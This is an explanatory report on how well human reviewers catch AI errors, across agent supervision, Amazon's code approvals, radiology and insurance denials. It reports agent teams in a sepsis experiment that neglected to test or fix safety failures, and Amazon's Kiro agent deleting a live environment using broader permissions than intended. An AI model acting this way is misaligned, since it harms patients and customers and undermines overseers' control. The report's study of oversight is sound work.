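A much larger experiment suggests that people are also more lenient with machines than with people. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised study of more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed AI rather than another person had given it. Grading is simpler than supervising an agent, but the teachers were experts in the work they were checking, and many people who supervise agents are not.

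Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervision gets worse the longer people do it. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become less able to recognise mistakes. Developers who supervise programming agents, for example, start to assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Companies also train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could make later agents worse.

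Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in practice. Asking for fewer approvals could also help. In an invented example, a person who approves all of an agent's actions catches 40% of the faults at every level of risk, while one who approves only the riskiest tenth is more alert and catches 90% of the faults there. If that tenth contains half of all faults, the second person catches 45% of the total. This advantage disappears if nobody can tell in advance which actions are risky.

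Much of the evidence for this decline comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots. The decline also seems to conflict with the finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. Both could be true, since people may step in more often and still miss more errors. A firm could test this by planting errors in an agent's work and measuring how many supervisors catch over several months.

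### When agents supervise one another

Firms that can't review everything may ask agents to check each other, but a team of agents can be less careful than a single agent. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams were better at reaching business goals but followed their developers' aims less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

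In their main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each of those 27 and $500 to discharge everyone else, the average would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching more cases.

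In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But more capable models didn't always have wider gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

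Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviors.

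They also tried changing how the teams worked:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain explained by more testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 | 62% |

Only the combination of a safety lead and a written specification worked reliably across models. The specification did little to increase testing and seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. The group chat's average gain was too uncertain to rule out chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

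The safety lead was responsible for ensuring that the complete system was safe and had permission to change any part of it. Other ways of assigning responsibility were less effective. Teams did not reliably improve when every programmer was told to take personal responsibility for safety, or when programmers had to report concerns to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them. A firm that makes someone accountable for its agents may get little protection unless that person can also test and change the whole process.

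The evidence has limits. All the models were versions of Claude, and another Claude model judged which agents had tested the system or tried to fix it. These behaviors also explained the gap less well in the news task. The safety lead was an AI agent too, and could read every file without getting tired. A human lead would have different blind spots, which is useful in a check, but would have to find time to read the files.

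## Software: Amazon's senior-engineer approvals

AI writes code faster than people can review it, so software companies already struggle to find reviewers with enough time. In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that less experienced engineers there would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any such requirement. The newspaper and Amazon also disagree about how much AI was to blame for the outages, which affects what an approver could have done to prevent them.

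### Two sets of outages

The earlier trouble was at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, in mid-December 2025. Engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a cost calculator that customers use. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push a change. But it had its operator's permissions, which allowed more access than expected, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

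Amazon blames the misconfigured permissions, not AI, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. Even so, it made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. According to Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*, the Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon has said that this incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, and has also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

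The retail outages did far more damage. On March 2, 2026, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, the website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. The reported loss that day was 6.3 million orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon blamed the longer outage on a faulty software deployment.

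Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, devoted part of a weekly meeting on March 10 to the failures. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single failure affected many systems or customers. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI as a factor was deleted before the meeting.

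Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

Both accounts could be partly right, because Treadwell's note described a pattern over several months, while Amazon's statement covers outages within about a week. Treadwell may also have announced a rule that Amazon then dropped or narrowed. Job cuts are another possible cause of the outages. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of layoffs, although Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages.

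### Which changes the rule would have covered

A second person would probably have prevented the December incident, since a request to delete a live environment is hard to miss. The bad advice in March would have been harder to catch, because an approver sees the proposed change but not necessarily the wiki page behind it. A senior engineer might know that the page is out of date, which is a good reason to require senior approvers. But an engineer who consulted the same page, or asked the same AI tool, could easily approve the mistake.

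A bigger weakness is that seniority and AI use indicate, at best, how likely a change is to be wrong. They say little about how much damage it can do, which depends on the system it affects. Consider a firm that makes 1,000 changes a week, with invented numbers:

| Changes | Number a week | Chance of a fault | Cost of a fault | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical systems: AI-assisted, by junior or mid-level engineers | 20 | 2% | $1 million | $400,000 |
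| Critical systems: all others | 30 | 1% | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Other systems: AI-assisted, by junior or mid-level engineers | 580 | 2% | $1,000 | $11,600 |
| Other systems: all others | 370 | 1% | $1,000 | $3,700 |

A rule based on seniority and AI use sends 600 changes to senior engineers and covers 58% of the expected loss, while a rule based on critical systems sends 50 and covers 98%. If the senior engineers have 100 hours a week for this work, they can spend ten minutes on each change under the first rule and two hours under the second.

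The AI condition also excludes less as engineers use AI for more of their work. Amazon's leaders set a goal of having 80% of engineers use Kiro every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Some of the worst failures may fall outside the rule. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

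### The 90-day reset

Amazon's next step was closer to the rule based on critical systems. Internal documents described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect functions such as ordering and payments. Canadian Occupational Safety reported that engineers working on these systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and follow automated reliability checks. The stated aim was to add "controlled friction" where a mistake would do the most harm.

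One would expect this from a firm that bears much of the loss. Amazon loses revenue when its checkout fails, even if some shoppers come back later, so it has a reason to pay for checks there. But the approach depends on Amazon knowing which systems are critical. If checkout relies on a minor service that isn't on Amazon's list of critical systems, a fault there can still stop orders.

The 90-day period that began in March would have ended in June, but Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results. If outages fell, it would be hard to tell whether the approvals, the automated checks or fewer releases were responsible.

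In October, Amazon published a memo on what it expects of its engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, presents it as a decision to judge engineers by outcomes rather than by the tools they use. The memo urges engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible. It also admits that some teams have measured progress by AI use or by the number of code changes and reviews. It calls such measures "deeply flawed", though it says they have tracked real results well so far. Counting reviews risks encouraging engineers to read less of each change, since that is the quickest way to complete more reviews.

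### What happens to review when code is cheap

If AI makes code faster to write, review becomes the bottleneck, and it is also where people might stop a fault before it reaches a shared production system. The focus mechanism suggests that engineers should get better at review because they spend less time writing, assuming the amount to review stays the same. If an engineer spends ten hours reviewing ten changes and the number of changes triples, AI has to free another 20 hours to keep reviews as careful as before.

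Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, models what happens when it doesn't. If N is the number of engineers and T is the amount of text that AI processes for each of them, measured in tokens, then

output = A × N^(α + β) × T^β × e^(−λT)

A stands for how well organized the firm's engineering is, and α and β set how much people and AI contribute. As T rises, output first grows because AI produces more, then falls because engineers spend too much time reviewing. Output peaks at T = β ÷ λ, where λ measures how quickly reviewing overloads engineers. With illustrative values of 0.4 for β and 0.008 per million tokens for λ, the peak is at 50 million tokens per engineer per month.

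In the model, people review what AI writes, but a firm can avoid the slowdown by reviewing less. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that did this. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the main version. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

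| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share labeled as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

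The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If the starting shares in the table describe early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number of changes with written comments also rose, by about two-thirds. People therefore did more careful review in total, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

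After the goal was set, pull requests labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author.

The coarse measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may not have been catching much before. Some faults may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss incidents and maintenance problems. Other research they cite is mixed. One study of open-source projects linked an AI coding tool to lasting complexity, while a controlled experiment found no penalty for later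 maintenance.

Even if the fault rate stayed constant, a shared system would have more outages as the number of changes grew. If one change in 10,000 causes a serious outage, a firm that makes 1,000 changes a week has about five such outages a year. With 3.1 times as many changes, it has about 16.

The company's experience may not be typical, since it put no limit on spending for AI tools, but developers elsewhere describe similar pressures. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered questions about changes in review, 71% said they now focused more on things like design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In addition, 50% agreed and 28% disagreed that review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, a change that could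 make future reviewers harder to train.

Developers who used AI to review code had at least as much difficulty keeping up with the volume as those who didn't. Those with the most to review may be the most likely to try AI, so this doesn't prove that AI review is useless. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and the results are self-reported. Respondents rated other measures as more helpful, such as more organizational support for review and requiring authors to check their code more before submitting it.

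Whether people review code may depend more on how much a contributor submits than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very prolific accounts caused it. Among the most prolific accounts, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that stayed active throughout.

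None of these studies measured the catch rate, so they can't show how many faults a senior engineer's approval would stop. Organizations disagree about whether to rely on human review. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from Debian, which makes an open-source operating system, require human review of every pull request, according to Newman and colleagues.

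### Limiting the damage without finding the fault

In its account of the wiki incident, Amazon said its systems had allowed one team's error "to have broader impact than it should have". A firm can also limit the impact of errors that nobody spots beforehand. In a staged release, it gives a change to a small share of users first and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. With automatic rollback, software restores the previous version when error rates rise. Permission limits prevent a person or an AI agent from changing certain systems.

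In the March 5 outage, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in six hours, or about 1.05 million an hour. If the faulty change had first reached only 1% of shoppers and software had reversed it after ten minutes, Amazon would have lost about 1,750 orders. An approver who catches 80% of such faults would reduce the average loss to 1.26 million orders per fault, because the 20% missed would still cause the full outage. To match the staged release, the approver would have to catch 99.97%. This comparison assumes that the fault shows up immediately in the small group and that reversing the change fixes it.

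Those assumptions often fail. Software that watches for crashes may not detect a wrong delivery date. Rolling back a change doesn't restore deleted data unless the firm has a copy, so limiting permissions or requiring approval beforehand matters more for deletions. Permissions can be wrong too, as they were in December. The people who set permissions and rollback thresholds make far fewer decisions than code reviewers, but each decision can affect every later release.

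Approval and containment also work well together. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. It also recommends rollback, and simulated outages to test how far a failure would spread. An approver could then focus on whether a change can be reversed and how many customers it will reach at first, which is easier to judge than whether every line is right.

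### The outages of November 2026

Outages in November 2026 showed some limits of these controls and how easily people can blame AI for failures it didn't cause. Microsoft 365 failed worldwide on November 11. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network led to the longest nationwide halt to US flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the following week.

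*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. Someone comparing outage counts from before and after companies adopted AI coding tools could still blame the tools for all of these outages.

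The known connection to AI was indirect. AI had helped find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations rushed to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to believe the disruptions were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported.

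Microsoft traced its failure partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it began deploying over the summer. A firm that releases a change in stages and watches each group of users for a few hours or days would miss a defect that stays hidden for months. Staging is also a problem for security fixes, because attackers now use AI to study a patch and work out which flaw it repairs. Installing the patch in stages limits the damage if it is faulty, but leaves the remaining systems open to attack until they are patched.

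## Medical imaging: people kept, with mixed results

The evidence on catch rates is better in medicine than in software, because researchers can give doctors cases that experts have already diagnosed, add correct or incorrect advice from AI, and count the mistakes. They have done this most often with doctors who read scans.

### What radiologists do and what AI does

A radiologist reads a scan, compares it with earlier scans and the patient's history, discusses difficult cases with the doctor who ordered it, and signs a report. These tasks are quality complements, so if the radiologist misses a blood clot, carefully discussing the rest of the scan does the patient little good.

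AI mostly helps read scans and, increasingly, write reports. According to Knowable Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI as of early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Some mark suspicious areas or alert radiologists to urgent scans, and others draft reports. In June, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to its tool for drafting chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That status speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't allow Aidoc to sell the tool.

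Radiologists still read nearly all scans themselves, partly because the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Regulators are therefore helping to keep people on a dangerous task that machines already do well, which the O-ring models wouldn't predict. If people kept only the tasks where they most outperform machines, radiologists would hand over much of the reading and spend more time on consultation. Under the chaining model, AI would do even more of the work, reading the scan and drafting the report, with one check at the end.

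The number of radiologists has also grown. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, because AI would do better within five years. The American College of Radiology reports that the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. A different count, in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, puts the total at 38,306 in 2022, about 12% more than in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to grow another 5% by 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis.

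The number of scans has grown even faster than the number of radiologists, so AI may still be saving labor despite these figures. But Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which findings are false (Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026)).

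### One radiologist or two

The clearest attempt to focus human attention where the risk is highest is MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

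The radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results, which add the cancers that screening missed. Doctors diagnose these interval cancers after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

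| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |

The data are consistent with AI-supported screening leading to anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, though headlines reported a 12% cut. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and the result only just met that standard. There is stronger evidence that it found a larger share of cancers.

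The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have harmed the patient.

Even so, a screening program uses its radiologists well if it nearly halves the reading they do without missing more cancers. The method suits mammography because a missed cancer is a serious loss on any scan, so the chance of cancer is a reasonable guide to the expected loss. The same rule would work badly for Amazon's code changes, where a change that is unlikely to be faulty can still stop every order if it is.

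The trial changed the number of readers and gave them the AI's marks at the same time, so it can't show which change helped. One plausible explanation is that radiologists and AI miss different things. Langlotz describes an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were independent, only 0.5% of nodules would escape both. But that requires the radiologist to keep looking after the AI has found nothing.

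### Mammograms that no doctor reads

AI has occasionally been approved to work without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines images of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for AI that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal.

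Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the potential saving is large. However, the main study behind the certification tested AI as support for radiologists, who still read the mammograms. Among 463,094 women at 12 German sites, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the cases read with it may have differed from those read without it.

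Vara doesn't expect screening programs to adopt the new mode immediately, and national guidelines may not allow it. If programs do adopt it, radiologists will no longer check the scans on which the AI is most confident. That is efficient if the confidence is justified, but if the AI confidently labels a scan with cancer as normal, no radiologist will read it.

### How often doctors catch the AI's mistakes

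Doctors who read the scan still miss many of the computer's errors. In a 2004 study of mammograms by Alberdi and co-authors, experienced physicians failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases, according to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020). The software of that time was much cruder, but a recent experiment with a different kind of diagnosis gives a similar failure rate.

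An experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* on November 13, 2026, tested whether physicians notice when an AI gets worse. Neely (2026) summarizes the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had deteriorated, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

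The AI was always wrong in the last stage, so every correct answer there came from a physician who had rejected its advice. The physicians therefore caught at least 58% of the errors, even though most never reported that the system was failing. That stage also used deliberately mismatched audio and visual cues, which may have made the cases harder and accounted for some of the fall.

One popular remedy is to have doctors form their own view before they see the AI's answer. In the last stage, doctors who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Perhaps people doubt themselves too much when a machine disagrees with a view they have just formed. But the groups were too small to conclude that the remedy does harm.

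The study describes its findings as initial evidence. It tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most real systems would. A gradual decline might be harder to notice, but it would also give physicians more time to learn how the system behaves.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to track how trust in AI changed over time among 389 radiologists at one US health system, who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The AI put scans with a suspected clot at the top of the queue. Radiologists rejected 30% of its suspected clots in the first year and 12% by the second. They disagreed with only 2% to 3% of its negative results throughout.

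This could mean that radiologists learned how accurate the AI was, or that automation bias set in. The rejection rate isn't enough to tell which. Radiologists who reject 12% of the flags are dismissing some real clots if only 5% of the flags are wrong, but accepting many false ones if 25% are wrong. Patient deaths stayed roughly unchanged after the hospitals introduced the AI, which makes a large harm less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

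Individual radiologists also differed widely. Even after years of using the AI, some rejected half of its suspected clots and others accepted nearly all of them. A hospital that assumes all its radiologists catch errors at the same rate will be wrong about most of them. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, recommends monitoring how often each radiologist accepts the AI's results. If a radiologist accepts 99 out of 100 results from an AI that is only 95% accurate, at least four of the accepted results must be wrong. But a radiologist who accepts 95 out of 100 may still have rejected correct results and accepted wrong ones, so hospitals would learn more by planting errors, as Neely suggests.

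### When to use the AI, the doctor or both

If doctors often handle AI's advice badly, they might do better without it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past chest X-ray cases. The radiologists estimated the chance of various conditions with or without the AI's prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared these estimates with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

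The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their average performance, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions also made them about 4% slower. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved the radiologists' work, while uncertain predictions made it worse. Access to clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

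To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources of information. In terms of odds, the version that fitted best is

reported odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (AI's evidence)^0.26

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction alone would change the usual odds of the condition. An exponent of 1 would give that evidence full weight, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both were based on the same X-ray.

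Suppose a condition is present in 10% of patients, the radiologist sees nothing unusual and also estimates 10%, and the AI estimates 50%. The AI's evidence multiplies the odds by nine. According to the formula, the radiologist will report about 20%. If the AI found something entirely new, the right answer is 50%, and the radiologist has moved too little. If the AI's estimate came from a harmless shadow that the radiologist had already dismissed, the right answer is still 10%, and the radiologist has moved too far.

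This result is consistent with the heart-sound experiment, where physicians relied on the AI too much, if doctors give a machine's output roughly the same weight whether it is right or wrong. They would then underuse it when it is right and follow it too often when it is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. For one lung condition, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, a radiologist should be involved in the 51% of cases where the AI's prediction is uncertain, mostly without seeing that prediction. Radiologists should see the prediction in many more cases if they could combine it correctly with their own information.

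*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with data from 159 of the same radiologists. Choosing the method case by case improved the average score by 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with using the best single method for every case. As the assumed cost of human time rose, the best policy became using AI alone.

The plan has practical problems. A radiologist who receives only the cases where the AI is unsure will soon realize this, and may start to expect disease. The AI also dates from 2019, and a newer system would probably be confident about more cases, leaving fewer for radiologists. And the AI was scored against the judgment of five specialists, so it would be marked wrong if it was right and all five were wrong.

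Several differences may explain why AI did not help in this experiment when Swedish radiologists found more cancers with it. The Swedish trial involved different software and a narrower task, and radiologists used the AI in their ordinary work for many months instead of in a short study. The trial also used the AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan, which can help even if none of them handles its advice well.

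Choosing the right people to check AI's work might also help. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data for all 227 radiologists and found that, among those with similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI. For each standard deviation in this trait, the gain was larger by about half a percentage point of accuracy, though the difference was not statistically clear in some of the smaller groups. Still, a hospital could measure this trait before deciding who reviews AI's work.

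### What happens to doctors' skills

A doctor's check on the AI also depends on what the doctor can do without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks possible growths on the screen. Knowable Magazine reports that an analysis of 43 trials found that doctors detect more adenomas with this help. In a 2025 study in Poland, Budzyń and colleagues looked at what happened when the AI was off.

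The study compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four centers performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

According to the review, the study wasn't randomized, and a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect, and that nobody has an established solution if it is real.

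The speed of the change suggests that these doctors hadn't forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, experience fades over years, but this decline appeared within three months in doctors with long careers. The study's suggested explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem could be easier to reverse than lost expertise, perhaps by having doctors work regularly without AI. This reasoning doesn't extend to trainees who have never worked without AI, and the study didn't include any.

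### Failures that every hospital shares

A missed cancer or blood clot can kill, so a single mistake does the most damage to a patient when it happens in reading the scan. Radiologists still read scans, and in the Swedish trial one radiologist working with AI did at least as well as two without it. Keeping a person at this step seems to work for the ordinary errors that occur every week.

A tail loss would more likely come from one fault in a system that many hospitals use. Vara has given different figures for its share of Germany's organized breast screening, but most are half or more. The lowest monthly total it has given is 150,000 screenings. At six cancers per 1,000 women, those screenings would include about 900 cancers a month. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty update made the AI label 10% of these cancers clearly normal. If no radiologist read those scans, 90 women a month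 would get a false all-clear. If a radiologist read each one and caught 60% of the AI's mistakes, the number would fall to 36.

That is a large reduction, but the radiologists would be unlikely to notice that the system had failed. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 30 cancers and would miss roughly one more because of the fault. Each miss would look like an ordinary error, and the update would stay in use. The heart-sound experiment suggests that many doctors wouldn't realize the system had deteriorated even if it failed far more often.

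Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish oversight of individual outputs from oversight of a system across many cases. Only oversight across many cases has much chance of exposing a fault like this. In the national figures, a shortfall of 90 from an expected 900 cancers would stand out within a month, because chance usually moves the total by about 30. A single site with 2,000 screenings a month would miss about one of 12 expected cancers, which would not stand out because chance alone moves its total by three or four.

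Vara's monitoring software tracks cancer detection, equipment changes and other signals at each site. If these signals move outside set limits, it returns the site to full radiologist reading. This could catch a large failure at one clinic, but someone has to combine the sites' data to catch a small failure that affects all of them. That person also needs the authority to withdraw the update everywhere.

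Returning to human reading of every mammogram also requires enough radiologists. If AI had been clearing half of all mammograms, the number that people had to read would immediately double, and many of the readers would be out of practice with the kind of cases AI had been clearing. A screening program that had reduced its staff to match the smaller workload would have to delay screenings or keep using an AI it no longer trusted.

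## Required sign-offs: insurance denials and court filings

Radiologists still read scans partly because regulators recommend it, but the law goes further in two other fields. Many US states require a doctor to review the file before a health insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, and American courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents.

Doctors who sign insurance denials and lawyers who sign court filings have different reasons to be careful. A wrong denial harms the patient and can save the insurer money, so the insurer gains little from a doctor who looks closely. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist can be fined and publicly embarrassed, and can check whether a case exists in about a minute. If people examine work properly whenever checking is quick and mistakes hurt them, lawyers should catch nearly all invented citations.

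### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna, in an article that later became testimony before the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The software checked whether Cigna covered the billed treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, a Cigna doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a month.

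At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Even if the doctors examined some claims properly and signed the rest in bulk, 100 hours is only enough for 1,200 five-minute reviews, so for nearly all the denials the signature can't have worked as a check.

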